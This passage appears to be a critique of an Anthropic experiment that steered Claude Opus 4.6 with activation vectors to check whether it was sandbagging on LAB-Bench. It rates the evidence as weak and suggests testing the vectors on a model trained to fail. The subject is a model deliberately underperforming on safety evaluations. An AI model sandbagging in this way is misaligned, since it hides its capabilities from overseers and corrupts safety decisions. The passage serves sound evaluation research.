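| Transfer | A different test from those that determine the safeguards | Weak |
| Coverage | Two sets of multiple-choice questions | Weak |
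| Independent review | An in-house experiment, with no reported outside repeat | None |

Without a model known to sandbag for comparison, the flat score may mean only that the steering did not work. The vector for testing versus conversation did change behaviour in the audits, but that doesn't show that it can bring out a hidden ability.

Anthropic gave the result little weight, which seems right. It called the investigation preliminary and noted that LAB-Bench was not one of the tests its safety policy required. It released Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, the standard it had adopted as a precaution for Opus 4. It based its conclusion that the model did not need the stricter standard for automated AI research mainly on staff impressions and an internal survey. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher.

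Anthropic could strengthen the biology experiment with fairly little effort by trying the same vectors on a copy of the model trained to fail LAB-Bench. It could then repeat the procedure on the weapons tests, starting with the two tasks where it could not explain why later versions did worse.
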